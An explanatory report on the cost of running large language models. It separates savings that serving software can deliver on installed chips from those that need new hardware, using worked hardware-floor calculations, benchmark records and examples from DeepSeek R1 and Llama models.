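# Which cuts in AI inference cost software can deliver, and which must wait for new hardware

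## What it costs to run an AI model, and why the split matters

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Training, the earlier stage, sets the model's internal numbers. A developer pays for training once per version of a model, but inference costs money every time somebody uses the model, because each use occupies expensive chips. The cost of a given amount of output has fallen fast, partly because of better software on the same chips and partly because of better chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the interval between new chips at roughly a year and the interval between software releases at roughly a week. Estimating how much cheaper a system could become by next spring therefore requires separating the savings from software and the savings from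 new chips.

### How a language model answers a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce a token, a computer multiplies a numerical representation of the text by these weights, layer after layer. This work is done by accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. An accelerator keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and must read them into the processor before it can multiply by them. Its speed is therefore limited either by how many multiplications it can do per second or by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory per second, whichever limit it reaches first.

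A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. Thousands of tokens share one reading of the weights, so this phase is heavy on arithmetic. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each step does very little arithmetic but reads a lot of data, because it needs the weights again and also the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens. The cache lets the model relate the next token to everything before it without recomputing the whole text at each step, but it is large. Patel and colleagues put it at about 500 megabytes for an input of 8,192 tokens to DeepSeek R1, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

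Reading all the weights to produce one token for one user would be very wasteful, so providers group requests into batches that share the cost of loading the weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, compares batches to trains that leave about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. The more requests a batch carries, the less each one costs. He says the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. Batching cannot cut the cost to zero, because each request still needs its own KV cache and some arithmetic of its own.

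Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but memory has to hold all of them. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 671 gigabytes, more than twice the 288 gigabytes that Pope gives for a chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation. The model must therefore be split over several chips, which exchange data as they work. How well this works depends on the serving software, which schedules requests, divides the model over chips and runs its calculations, and on its kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator.

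### What a token costs

The accounting is simple:

*cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ millions of tokens the chip produces in an hour*

A chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second makes 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.17. Doubling its speed at the same hourly price would halve that cost. *Cost per million tokens*, an entry in the glossary to SemiAnalysis' benchmark, uses the same formula.

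The hourly cost is mostly the purchase price of equipment, spread over the years the owner expects to use it. Epoch AI, a research institute, models a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia GB200 servers and estimates that it costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. In that model, each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, while each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents because the building lasts longer. Electricity comes to about $0.6 million per megawatt-year, or 7% of the total, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that draws 71% of its rated power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overhead. Free electricity would take about one cent off the 17 cents in the example.

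The assumed lifespan of the computing equipment matters far more. Epoch's annual cost for the whole site would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, so this assumption alone can change the estimated cost of a token almost twofold. The cost also depends on who is paying, and renters pay more than owners. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* put a large cloud company's cost of owning a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour, and of owning the older H100 at $1.17. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted rental price of $5.45 an hour for GPUs released since 2024 and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100. The $3 in the example is a round number between these.

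The other input, tokens per second, is even harder to pin down because a chip has no single speed. To stream text faster to each user, a provider must run smaller batches, which spreads the hourly cost over fewer tokens. Patel and colleagues price DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 at about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and at about $4 when each receives 125. The count also depends on which tokens are included. Input tokens cost much less than output tokens, so a figure that combines the two looks better than one for output alone.

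Idle time also raises the cost per token. As *A Concurrency-Aware Methodology for LLM Infrastructure Cost Estimation* points out, the usual formula divides by the chip's maximum throughput, which real traffic seldom reaches. The insurer GEICO, writing about self-hosted models in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, estimates that a GPU at 25% utilization costs about four times as much per token as it would at full load, which would raise the 17 cents to 67.

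### Cost is not price

Everything so far concerns cost, meaning what the provider spends. Outsiders see the price, which is what the customer pays. The gap between the two can be large, and it changes. Patel and colleagues examined the cloud company Crusoe, which sold DeepSeek R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. From their benchmark, they estimated costs of at most $0.226 and $2.955, so the price was almost six times the estimated cost for input and less than twice the estimated cost for output. The estimate assumes good serving software and no idle chips, so the true margins were probably thinner. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, had earlier found markups of less than a factor of two over GPU rental for two openly available Llama 3 models.

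Price is a poorer guide to cost when only one company sells a model. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing, rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic had cut the list price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus widened anyway. If they are right, Anthropic's cost per Opus token fell by more than two-thirds. They credit both better software and the replacement of older chips, so their estimate doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the fall may also come from a change of model, since the cheaper Opus was not the same model as the more expensive one.

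List prices can also mislead by overstating the average price a customer pays. Opus 4.7 lists at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Nishball and colleagues calculate that they pay an average of $0.99 per million tokens for their own work with AI agents. The agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and over 90% of that input is text the provider has already processed and stored, for which it charges $0.50 per million tokens.

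### Where a cut can come from

A chip's output equals its capacity, in multiplications or bytes read per second, times the share of that capacity in use, divided by the work each token takes. Put that into the identity and the cost of a token becomes

*cost per token = (hourly cost ÷ hourly capacity) × work per token ÷ share of capacity in use*

where capacity means whichever resource runs out first. Every cut must act on one of these terms. Engineers can reduce the work per token, for instance by storing the weights in fewer bits or by making the model smaller. They can put more of the chip's capacity to use, with fuller batches, better kernels or steadier traffic. Or the owner can get a chip that offers more capacity per dollar. The terms multiply, so halving the work, doubling the share in use and halving the price of capacity would together take the 17 cents to about 2.

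Nishball and colleagues give an example of how much the share in use can affect cost. One B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, produces about 1,000 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1 with plain serving software. It produces about 8,000 when the software gives prefill and decode separate chips and spreads the experts over many of them. At $3 an hour, this cuts the cost from $0.83 to $0.10 per million tokens. However, Patel and colleagues report that the leading laboratories already serve their models this way, so this eightfold gain over a naive set-up is no longer available to them.

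A better chip can lower the cost per token even if it costs more per hour. In SemiAnalysis's July 2026 comparison, a GB200 costs 59% more per hour than an H100, but it lowers the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second per user from $0.59 to $0.082 per million tokens. Because cost per token is hourly cost divided by throughput, these figures imply that the GB200 has about eleven times the H100's throughput.

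The price of capacity can also change without any engineering. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so a discount could lower costs immediately. But by May 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, the price of one-year H100 rental contracts had risen 40% from its October 2025 low. Such price changes don't affect how many tokens the world's chips can produce, so the safest way to compare software with hardware is to hold the hourly cost of a given chip fixed and count tokens per chip-hour.

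### The sorting rule

A software-limited saving is possible on chips already installed, while a hardware-limited saving needs chips, memory, factories or power not yet in place. This distinction doesn't depend on who does the work. For example, AI may help researchers design better chips faster, but the resulting savings are still hardware-limited because they can't begin until the chips are made and installed.

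Some savings run on installed chips but need a training run first, so they should be classed separately. One example is multi-token prediction, in which extra components in the model guess several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses in one pass, so that one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Patel and colleagues found that switching it on cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on a GB300, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, or about 21-fold. They measured this at 150 tokens a second per user, where batches are small and reading the weights accounts for most of the cost. In another of their comparisons, the cost fell from $0.251 to $0.057, a little over fourfold. The extra components have to be pretrained together with the rest of the model. DeepSeek had already done that, so R1 needed only a configuration change. The owner of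 a model without them would have to train again, which takes longer than a software update and adds the cost of using chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

Whether a saving counts as software or hardware can also depend on the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, can calculate directly with four-bit numbers, but the older H100 cannot. Nishball and colleagues find that the best GB300 set-up has about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 set-up when both use eight-bit numbers, and 32 times when the GB300 moves to four bits and the H100 stays at eight. For a company that already owns Blackwell chips, moving to four bits is a software change. A company with H100s would have to buy new chips to get much of the same gain. A claim that a saving comes from software is therefore incomplete unless it names the chip and the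 date, since the chips companies have installed change over time.

### Why anyone asks

Whether a cost cut can come from software or must wait for new hardware matters to anyone who buys or sells AI services, but it matters most in arguments about AI systems that can do research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and chip production would become one of the world's biggest priorities. The scenario assumes that running costs are already low.

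Suppose instead that the first AI able to do a researcher's work costs $2,000 an hour to run. Few employers would use it for ordinary research, but it could still work on its own serving software. If $1,900 of that cost were software-limited, a few months of this work might cut the hourly cost to $100. The same installed chips could then run twenty times as many copies, and the extra copies could look for further savings. 80,000 Hours notes that AI chip production is doubling roughly every year, and at that rate it would take more than four years to grow twentyfold. If most of the $2,000 were hardware-limited, the system would remain rare until better chips arrived, even if it had good ideas for designing them.

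Some of the software work is already automated. Patel and colleagues let Claude, Anthropic's model, launch benchmark runs on their clusters, read the results and try again. They also have it search the change logs of new serving software for settings that need updating, and they describe the outcome as imperfect but often a good starting point. This is routine tuning, far from inventing a new serving method. The savings that more capable AI systems could add depend on how far a model's present cost lies above its hardware floor, the lowest cost per token it could reach on a given chip with perfect serving software.

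## Calculating the lowest cost a chip allows

The lowest cost of running a model on a chip depends on the model's size and the chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and hourly price. People who write kernels use a similar calculation, the roofline model, to find whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a program's speed. Erdil extended this idea to whole language models in 2025. He points out that engineers who get 70 tokens a second from a model on their machine can't tell whether that is good without a calculated limit to compare it with.

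### One chip and a short input

In each decode step the chip reads every weight once, however many requests are in the batch. It also does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each request. Erdil assumes that the chip can read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two jobs:

*time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)*

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b is the batch size, and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second.

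Only the arithmetic grows with the batch. A provider can therefore add requests without slowing anyone down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms equal gives the best batch size:

*best batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × B)*

N cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the number format and is the same for small and large models. Each step produces one token per request, so dividing the time per step by b gives the chip time that one token uses:

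*chip time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ (b × B)) and (2 × N ÷ C)*

At the best batch size, both terms equal 2 × N ÷ C. This expression doesn't include bandwidth, so the cost of a token depends only on arithmetic. A smaller batch raises the cost per token because some arithmetic units sit idle, and nobody's text arrives faster. If the batch is larger, everyone's text arrives more slowly and the cost per token doesn't fall.

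When each weight takes two bytes, the best batch size is C ÷ B. This ratio is 139 for Nvidia's older V100 and 281 for the B200, based on the chip specifications in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). Nvidia has increased arithmetic capacity faster than bandwidth, so its newer chips need bigger batches to reach their lowest cost.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on an H100

Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, fits on one chip. According to Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, its 16-bit weights take up 16.06 gigabytes, and the H100's peak memory bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes a second. At two bytes each, the weights number 8.03 billion. Erdil puts the H100's peak speed at about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) 16-bit operations a second.

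Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion operations, which takes 16 microseconds. The best batch size is therefore about 300, where the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. At that size each user gets 209 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 62,000. A million tokens take 16 seconds of chip time, which costs $0.009 at $2 an hour. With a batch of one, the same million tokens would take 80 minutes and cost $2.66.

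No provider could sell tokens from this model at anything near $0.009, because the calculation leaves out the KV cache.

### Adding the KV cache

Every request has its own cache, and the chip rereads it at each step. If K is the size of one request's cache in bytes and A is the number of operations needed to relate the new token to the earlier ones, the formula becomes

*chip time per token = the larger of ((p × N ÷ b + K) ÷ B) and ((2 × N + A) ÷ C)*

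A larger batch spreads the time to read the weights over more tokens, but it does not reduce K, because each request has its own cache. Each token therefore takes at least the time needed to read one cache. For this reason, the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, as limited by bandwidth during decode at any batch size.

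Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. For each token of context, each layer stores a key and a value for eight attention heads, and each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers. That comes to 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 2,048 tokens needs 268 megabytes. The H100 takes 80 microseconds to read this, five times the 16 microseconds it takes to do the weight arithmetic. Beyond about 400 tokens of context, no batch size can keep the arithmetic units busy.

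Memory capacity also limits how many conversations the chip can serve at once. The H100's 80 gigabytes could hold caches for 300 such conversations, but only 238 once the weights are loaded. Reading the weights and caches takes 24 milliseconds and produces one token for each user, so each user gets about 42 tokens a second, and a million output tokens cost $0.056. That is six times the simple floor, even assuming perfect software.

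Generating text faster requires smaller batches. The table shows the formula's results for conversations of 2,048 tokens at four speeds. It includes the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 4,800 gigabytes a second of bandwidth and 141 gigabytes of memory. Both chips are priced at $2 an hour to isolate the effect of the memory.

| Minimum speed per user | H100: largest batch | H100: cost per million output tokens | H200: largest batch | H200: cost per million output tokens |
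|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | 238 | $0.056 | 387 | $0.036 |
| 100 tokens/s | 64 | $0.086 | 118 | $0.047 |
| 150 tokens/s | 23 | $0.160 | 59 | $0.063 |
| 200 tokens/s | 2 | $1.38 | 29 | $0.095 |

The saving from a new chip depends on the speed at which the provider serves. At 40 tokens a second, the better memory cuts the lowest possible cost by about a third. At 200, it cuts that cost by more than 90%, because the H100 needs nearly all of its available time to read the weights and has time left for at most two caches.

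For larger models and longer contexts, reading the cache can account for most of the cost. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they generate. On H100s at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. When a batch has more than seven requests, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights.

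Input tokens largely avoid this cost because prefill processes them together. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. The lowest possible cost of input tokens therefore depends mostly on arithmetic. Erdil calculates that decoding Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity at practical speeds and expects prefill to use 50% or more, which would make input tokens about a third as expensive as output tokens.

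### Splitting the model over several chips

Even a model small enough for one chip runs faster when several chips divide the reading and the arithmetic between them. But the chips must combine their partial results, in an operation called an all-reduce, before starting the next calculation. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, and Nvidia's communication library takes at least 6.8 microseconds for each. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its chips wait at least 2.2 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 460 tokens a second however many chips share the work.

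The wait also grows with the number of chips. In a simplified version of his model, Erdil lets it grow with the square root of that number, n:

*time per step = 2 × H × (√n − 1) + p × N ÷ (n × B)*

H is the number of layers times the all-reduces per layer times the delay between neighbouring chips. Adding chips shrinks the reading term but raises the waiting term, and setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest group size, n = (p × N ÷ (B × H))^(2/3). For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with a delay of one microsecond, H is 0.32 milliseconds and one H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights. The fastest group is therefore 26 chips, which gives each user 234 tokens a second.

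At that optimum, the time per step depends mainly on the cube root of the reading time, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens each step by only about 20%. Erdil concludes that network delay limits fast service on short inputs more than memory does.

It is debatable how much of the communication delay between chips belongs in a hardware floor. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a limit study from Nvidia's research group, assumes 0.2 microseconds per all-reduce for groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds for larger groups, based on fast experimental links. *AMMA* (2026) reports that sending just eight bytes between real GPUs took over 12 microseconds, compared with an ideal of 0.9. If most of that difference comes from the software that starts the transfer, better software could remove much of the delay, and including the measured figure in the floor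 would hide that saving.

Messages between chips also get bigger as the batch grows, whereas the whole batch shares each reading of the weights. Fast services therefore run below the lowest-cost batch size. In Davies and colleagues' model of Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second raises output per watt almost thirtyfold. How much speed providers give up for output depends on what customers will pay for. Erdil can reproduce market speeds and prices if he assumes that a token's value rises with about the cube of the speed at which it arrives.

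### A model of DeepSeek R1's size with a long context

DeepSeek R1 is a harder example because it is a mixture of experts and compresses its cache. Suppose each request has a context of 100,000 tokens and the model runs on B200s at $3 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 8,000 gigabytes a second of bandwidth and 192 gigabytes of memory.

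The compressed cache, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, holds 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes each, that makes 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes per request. (Erdil's figure of about 60 kilobytes leaves out the 64 numbers that encode position.) A B200 reads 7 gigabytes in 0.88 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes almost as long, 0.83 milliseconds in total. The 37 billion active parameters need only 74 billion operations per token, but each use of the compressed cache needs about 1.8 trillion.

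The chip therefore reaches its memory and arithmetic limits at nearly the same time. Reading the caches costs $0.73 per million output tokens even if everything else is free, while the active parameters alone would cost under $0.03.

The chips must also read the model's weights. A single token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a chip serving one request could skip most of them. The chips read about 64% of the experts for a batch of 32 and practically all of them for a batch of more than a hundred, according to Erdil's formula for randomly chosen experts. At that larger batch size, each step reads practically all 671 gigabytes of weights, at one byte per parameter. The table adds the complications one at a time.

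| Set-up | Speed per user | Requests served together | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, memory full | 42 tokens/s | 123 | $1.30 |
| 72 chips sharing one copy of the weights, memory full | 42 tokens/s | 1,871 | $0.77 |
| 72 chips, faster service | 100 tokens/s | 724 | $0.83 |
| the same, with 183 network waits of 12 microseconds | 100 tokens/s | 544 | $1.10 |
| the same, with 75% of peak bandwidth | 100 tokens/s | 384 | $1.56 |

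Eight chips can't serve at 100 tokens a second, because reading the weights alone takes them more than 10 milliseconds. With 72 chips, reading the weights is a small part of the cost. These calculations use Davies and colleagues' count of three waits per layer and Erdil's estimate that an H100 can sustain 75% of its bandwidth in practice. The calculations leave out the size of the messages between chips and any uneven load among the experts, both of which would raise the cost.

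The last three rows have the same model, speed and chips, yet the floor almost doubles between them. With the 1.5-microsecond network delay that Davies and colleagues assume, the network adds only three cents to the $0.83. Others can reproduce a floor for a large model only if they know the network delay, the fraction of peak bandwidth and the group size behind it.

### Which resource runs out first

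Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory and the connections between chips limit decode far more than arithmetic does. They note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold. All the trends they describe as making inference harder strain memory, including mixtures of experts, reasoning models that write long chains of thought, and long contexts, except diffusion models, which generate all their tokens at once and then refine them, and mainly need more arithmetic.

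They think chip designers have been wrong to optimize networks for bandwidth. Designers did so because training sends large messages, but decode sends many small ones, for which the delay per message matters more.

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* contradicts part of this diagnosis. In older models, attention does about one operation for each byte the chip reads, while current chips can do 200 to 300 in the time it takes to read a byte. Latent attention raises the figure more than a hundredfold, close to what the chip can handle. Serving many users at once has a similar effect on the experts. According to this analysis, attention no longer needs special hardware, and the remaining bottlenecks are network bandwidth and the uneven spread of work among experts. Davies and colleagues simulated random routing in DeepSeek's model and found that, in a batch of 64, the busiest expert gets about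 three times the average load, and the rest of the batch has to wait for it.

The worked example supports the claim about latent attention. The model does 256 operations per byte of cache, and the B200 can do 281 in the time it takes to read a byte, so neither memory nor arithmetic is much scarcer than the other. A chip with twice the bandwidth and no more arithmetic would lower the minimum cost only slightly. But this holds only for models with DeepSeek's kind of cache. For Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Large 2, Ma and Patterson are plainly right that memory is scarcer, and both sides agree about the network. Which resource is scarce has to be worked out for each model, because it can change with the design of the cache.

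### How well the formulas predict real speeds

Erdil checked his simplified model against speeds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, which are 41% and 64% of the model's maximums of 966 and 234. That is a respectable match for a formula with no fitted constants, since providers usually give up some speed to save money.

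His full model failed for Llama 3 70B, because the leading provider offered a combination of speed and price that it ruled out, even with the weights stored in 8 bits. Erdil attributes this to speculative decoding, which works like multi-token prediction except that a separate, smaller language model makes the guesses. Erdil's model assumes that every token needs its own reading of the weights, which isn't true with speculative decoding. The technique cuts the time per token by up to half, which brings the observed service within the limit.

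Davies and colleagues tested their formulas on one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted 146 microseconds, but a real H100 took 736, about five times as long. They attribute the gap to delays in launching kernels and poor loading of data in advance. For whole models, the formulas predicted speeds 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as those in a detailed simulation of a commercial chip.

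A later version of their study, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), predicted performance much more accurately, with a mean absolute error of 7.6% for language models running on existing hardware. A formula can only come that close if the measured systems already run near their limits or if it includes realistic software delays. The earlier fivefold gap makes the second explanation more likely. If so, the low error is evidence that the formula can predict the speed of today's systems, but weak evidence of how much lower the minimum cost is than today's. Other groups also model actual speed rather than the limit. *SynPerf* (2026) combines formulas with machine learning and reports up to 6.7 times less prediction error than earlier methods on chips not used in its training.

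Chen's measurements show how far a real program can fall short of its theoretical speed without batching. He timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, running one request at a time, as a robot or a single user at home would. With 2,048 tokens of context, the formula gives a minimum of 4.9 milliseconds per Llama 3.1 8B token on an H100, but Chen's figures imply about 16. The slower L4, with 300 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, reached 78% of its theoretical speed. He concludes that this kind of decode spends its time on memory traffic, but that faster memory doesn't speed it up in proportion.

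He attributes this to the time the computer's main processor takes to launch each kernel. A slow GPU is still running one kernel while the processor launches the next, but a fast GPU finishes early and has to wait for the launch. To test this, he recorded the sequence of kernels once and had the GPU replay it without the individual launches. The H100 became 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times, as he had predicted.

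The test supports his explanation, but most of the gap must have another cause. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model, the replay cut the H100's time per token from 14.8 milliseconds to 11.8, which is still about eight milliseconds above Chen's theoretical minimum of 3.9. Launch delay is probably a smaller problem for cloud services, since a launch takes about as long for a batch of 200 as for a batch of one. A delay that software can remove also doesn't raise the hardware floor. *LazyWeights* (2026) reports kernels that use 40% to 64% of the bandwidth on a small edge GPU.

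### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to calculate the floor from peak specifications, which chips can't sustain. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its advertised arithmetic and 75% of its bandwidth, which raises the simple floor for Llama 3.1 8B from $0.009 to $0.013. Network specifications need even more care, because the 900 gigabytes a second that Nvidia advertises for the H100's links to other GPUs is the total for both directions. Each direction gets 450, and Erdil halves this again for the communication method with the shortest delays. The opposite mistake is to base discounts like these on an ordinary program's performance. If the program was badly written, its waste raises the floor, and a saving that software could deliver appears to need new hardware.

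Leaving out the speed target causes a larger error. A provider with perfect software that serves Llama 3.1 8B on H100s at 150 tokens a second, with 2,048 tokens of context, would pay $0.16 per million tokens. That is about 18 times the simple floor of $0.009, but the provider can't close any of that gap without serving its customers more slowly or giving them shorter contexts. A valid comparison uses a floor calculated for the same speed, context length and hourly price as the measured cost.

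A floor also applies only to one model in one number format, while customers care about the task. Erdil estimates that serving Llama 3 70B at an efficient speed on H100s costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. The cheaper formats are good enough for any task where the coarser weights make no noticeable difference, and a smaller model that can do the same work would have an even lower floor. In the formula, perfect serving software only raises the batch size and removes waste. Changes to the model reduce N, p or K, and can take the cost of a task well below the correctly calculated floor for the original model.

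## Measuring how much faster installed chips could run

The hardware floor limits how much software could save on a given chip, but engineers may never reach that limit. Past software updates show how much they save in practice. Two software versions can be compared only on the same chip, with the same model and the same speed per user.

### Records on unchanged chips

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons updates about twice a year, comes close to these conditions. In its Closed Division, every company must run the same models. In the offline test, the system receives all the requests at once and can process them in whatever order is fastest. In the server test, requests arrive at random times, and users must get their first token promptly and the rest at or above a minimum speed.

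Nvidia compares results for its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, from rounds v5.1 and v6.0, which were six months apart. The table gives tokens per second per GPU.

| Model and test | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

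At $3 an hour per GPU, the gain in the first row would cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.29 to $0.10.

Part of that gain came from raw speed and part from handling the time limits better. A GPU serving DeepSeek R1 in the server test reached 50% of its offline speed in v5.1 and 82% in v6.0. The 2.77-fold gain is therefore a 1.68-fold gain in raw speed multiplied by a 1.65-fold gain from losing less speed to the time limits. Eliminating the remaining loss would raise the server result by only another 22% at the present offline speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that isn't a mixture of experts, the server result is already 96% of the offline one.

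These figures are Nvidia's account of its own product, and Nvidia chose which results to compare. It took the totals from MLCommons' published results and divided them by the number of GPUs, which MLPerf doesn't treat as a primary metric. Projecting the gains forward is a bigger problem, because the GB300 and DeepSeek R1 both entered the benchmark in v5.1. Engineers had had little time to tune their software for either, so the gain started from a low base.

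Nvidia's larger systems still lose some speed per GPU. Its v6.0 totals for four linked racks come to about 8,700 tokens a second per GPU offline and 5,400 in the server test, 12% and 33% below the single-rack results. Better software might recover some of this loss, but data also travels more slowly between racks than inside one.

### Gains shrink as a chip matures

Patel and colleagues rerun their InferenceX benchmark as new versions of the serving software come out, so their results show how the same chip changes from month to month. By February 2026 they had recorded these changes in throughput per GPU on DeepSeek R1:

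| Chip | Serving software | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | TensorRT-LLM, one server | four months from October 2025 | none |
| Nvidia B200 | SGLang | four months from October 2025 | doubled at some speeds per user |
| Nvidia GB200 | TensorRT-LLM with Dynamo | just over a month | maximum up 20% |
| AMD MI355X | SGLang, four-bit weights | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to doubled |

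TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo are Nvidia's serving programs, and SGLang is an open-source one. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia's software supported Hopper very well from the first day and that the H200 had always run close to its theoretical peak on this task, though they don't give a percentage.

The likely explanation is that software gains on one chip run out and each new chip makes more possible. A new chip has features that older kernels can't use, such as Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic or the fast links inside a 72-GPU rack, and engineers need months to write kernels that do. Next year's software savings therefore probably depend on how old the installed chips are. An owner of H200s has probably had most of the gains from better kernels, while an owner of newly delivered racks might see output double within a year.

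The evidence that gains stop altogether is weaker, because the H200 result covers only one model, one serving program and one server. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Patel and colleagues found that updates to vLLM, another open-source serving program, made both Hopper and Blackwell chips faster. They also found that running prefill and decode on separate chips beat a single-server setup at almost every speed per user. An owner whose H200s have stopped improving on one server might still gain by separating prefill and decode.

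*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for kernels written by AI agents, is a better guide to how quickly mature software changes. The team reruns the main production serving programs every day to keep its comparisons current. Over four months in 2026, the speed of those programs changed by between 1% and 9% for the median model.

### What the new software does differently

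Nvidia credits the gains on DeepSeek R1 in the server and offline tests to faster kernels and better load balancing. Some of the new kernels are fused, so one kernel does the work of several. With separate kernels, the first writes its results to HBM and the next reads them back. A fused kernel keeps them in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. In an example from *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026), two matrix multiplications in a row move 2.03 megabytes to and from an H100's memory and take at least 1.00 microsecond. When fused, they move 0.99 megabytes and take at least 0.82 microseconds, and arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory. Fusion also reduces the number of kernel launches, which Chen found add significant overhead on fast GPUs.

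Load balancing matters because groups of chips must wait for each other. In Nvidia's setup for DeepSeek R1, each group has its own copy of the attention weights and handles its own requests, but the groups must exchange data at every layer that contains experts. If one group receives several long inputs, the others sit idle until it catches up. Nvidia's update spreads the input processing more evenly among the groups.

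Nvidia used further techniques in a new interactive test, which requires five times the server test's minimum speed per user. One is to run prefill and decode on separate chips. When they share chips, each new request interrupts text generation for everyone else. The weight arithmetic for an 8,192-token input to DeepSeek R1 takes about 600 trillion operations, which would keep eight B200s busy for 34 milliseconds even at peak speed. At 50 tokens a second, each user should receive a token every 20 milliseconds, so a single input of this length delays everyone by more than a full step. To keep its promised speed, the provider has to admit fewer users or split the inputs into small pieces.

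When prefill and decode run on separate chips, one pool processes inputs and sends each finished KV cache over the network to a second pool, which only generates output. The provider can then choose the batch size and number of chips for each phase separately. Sending a 500-megabyte cache over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes 10 milliseconds, which delays only the new request. The provider must also guess the right ratio between the pools, since a day with unusually long inputs can overload the prefill chips while the decode chips sit idle.

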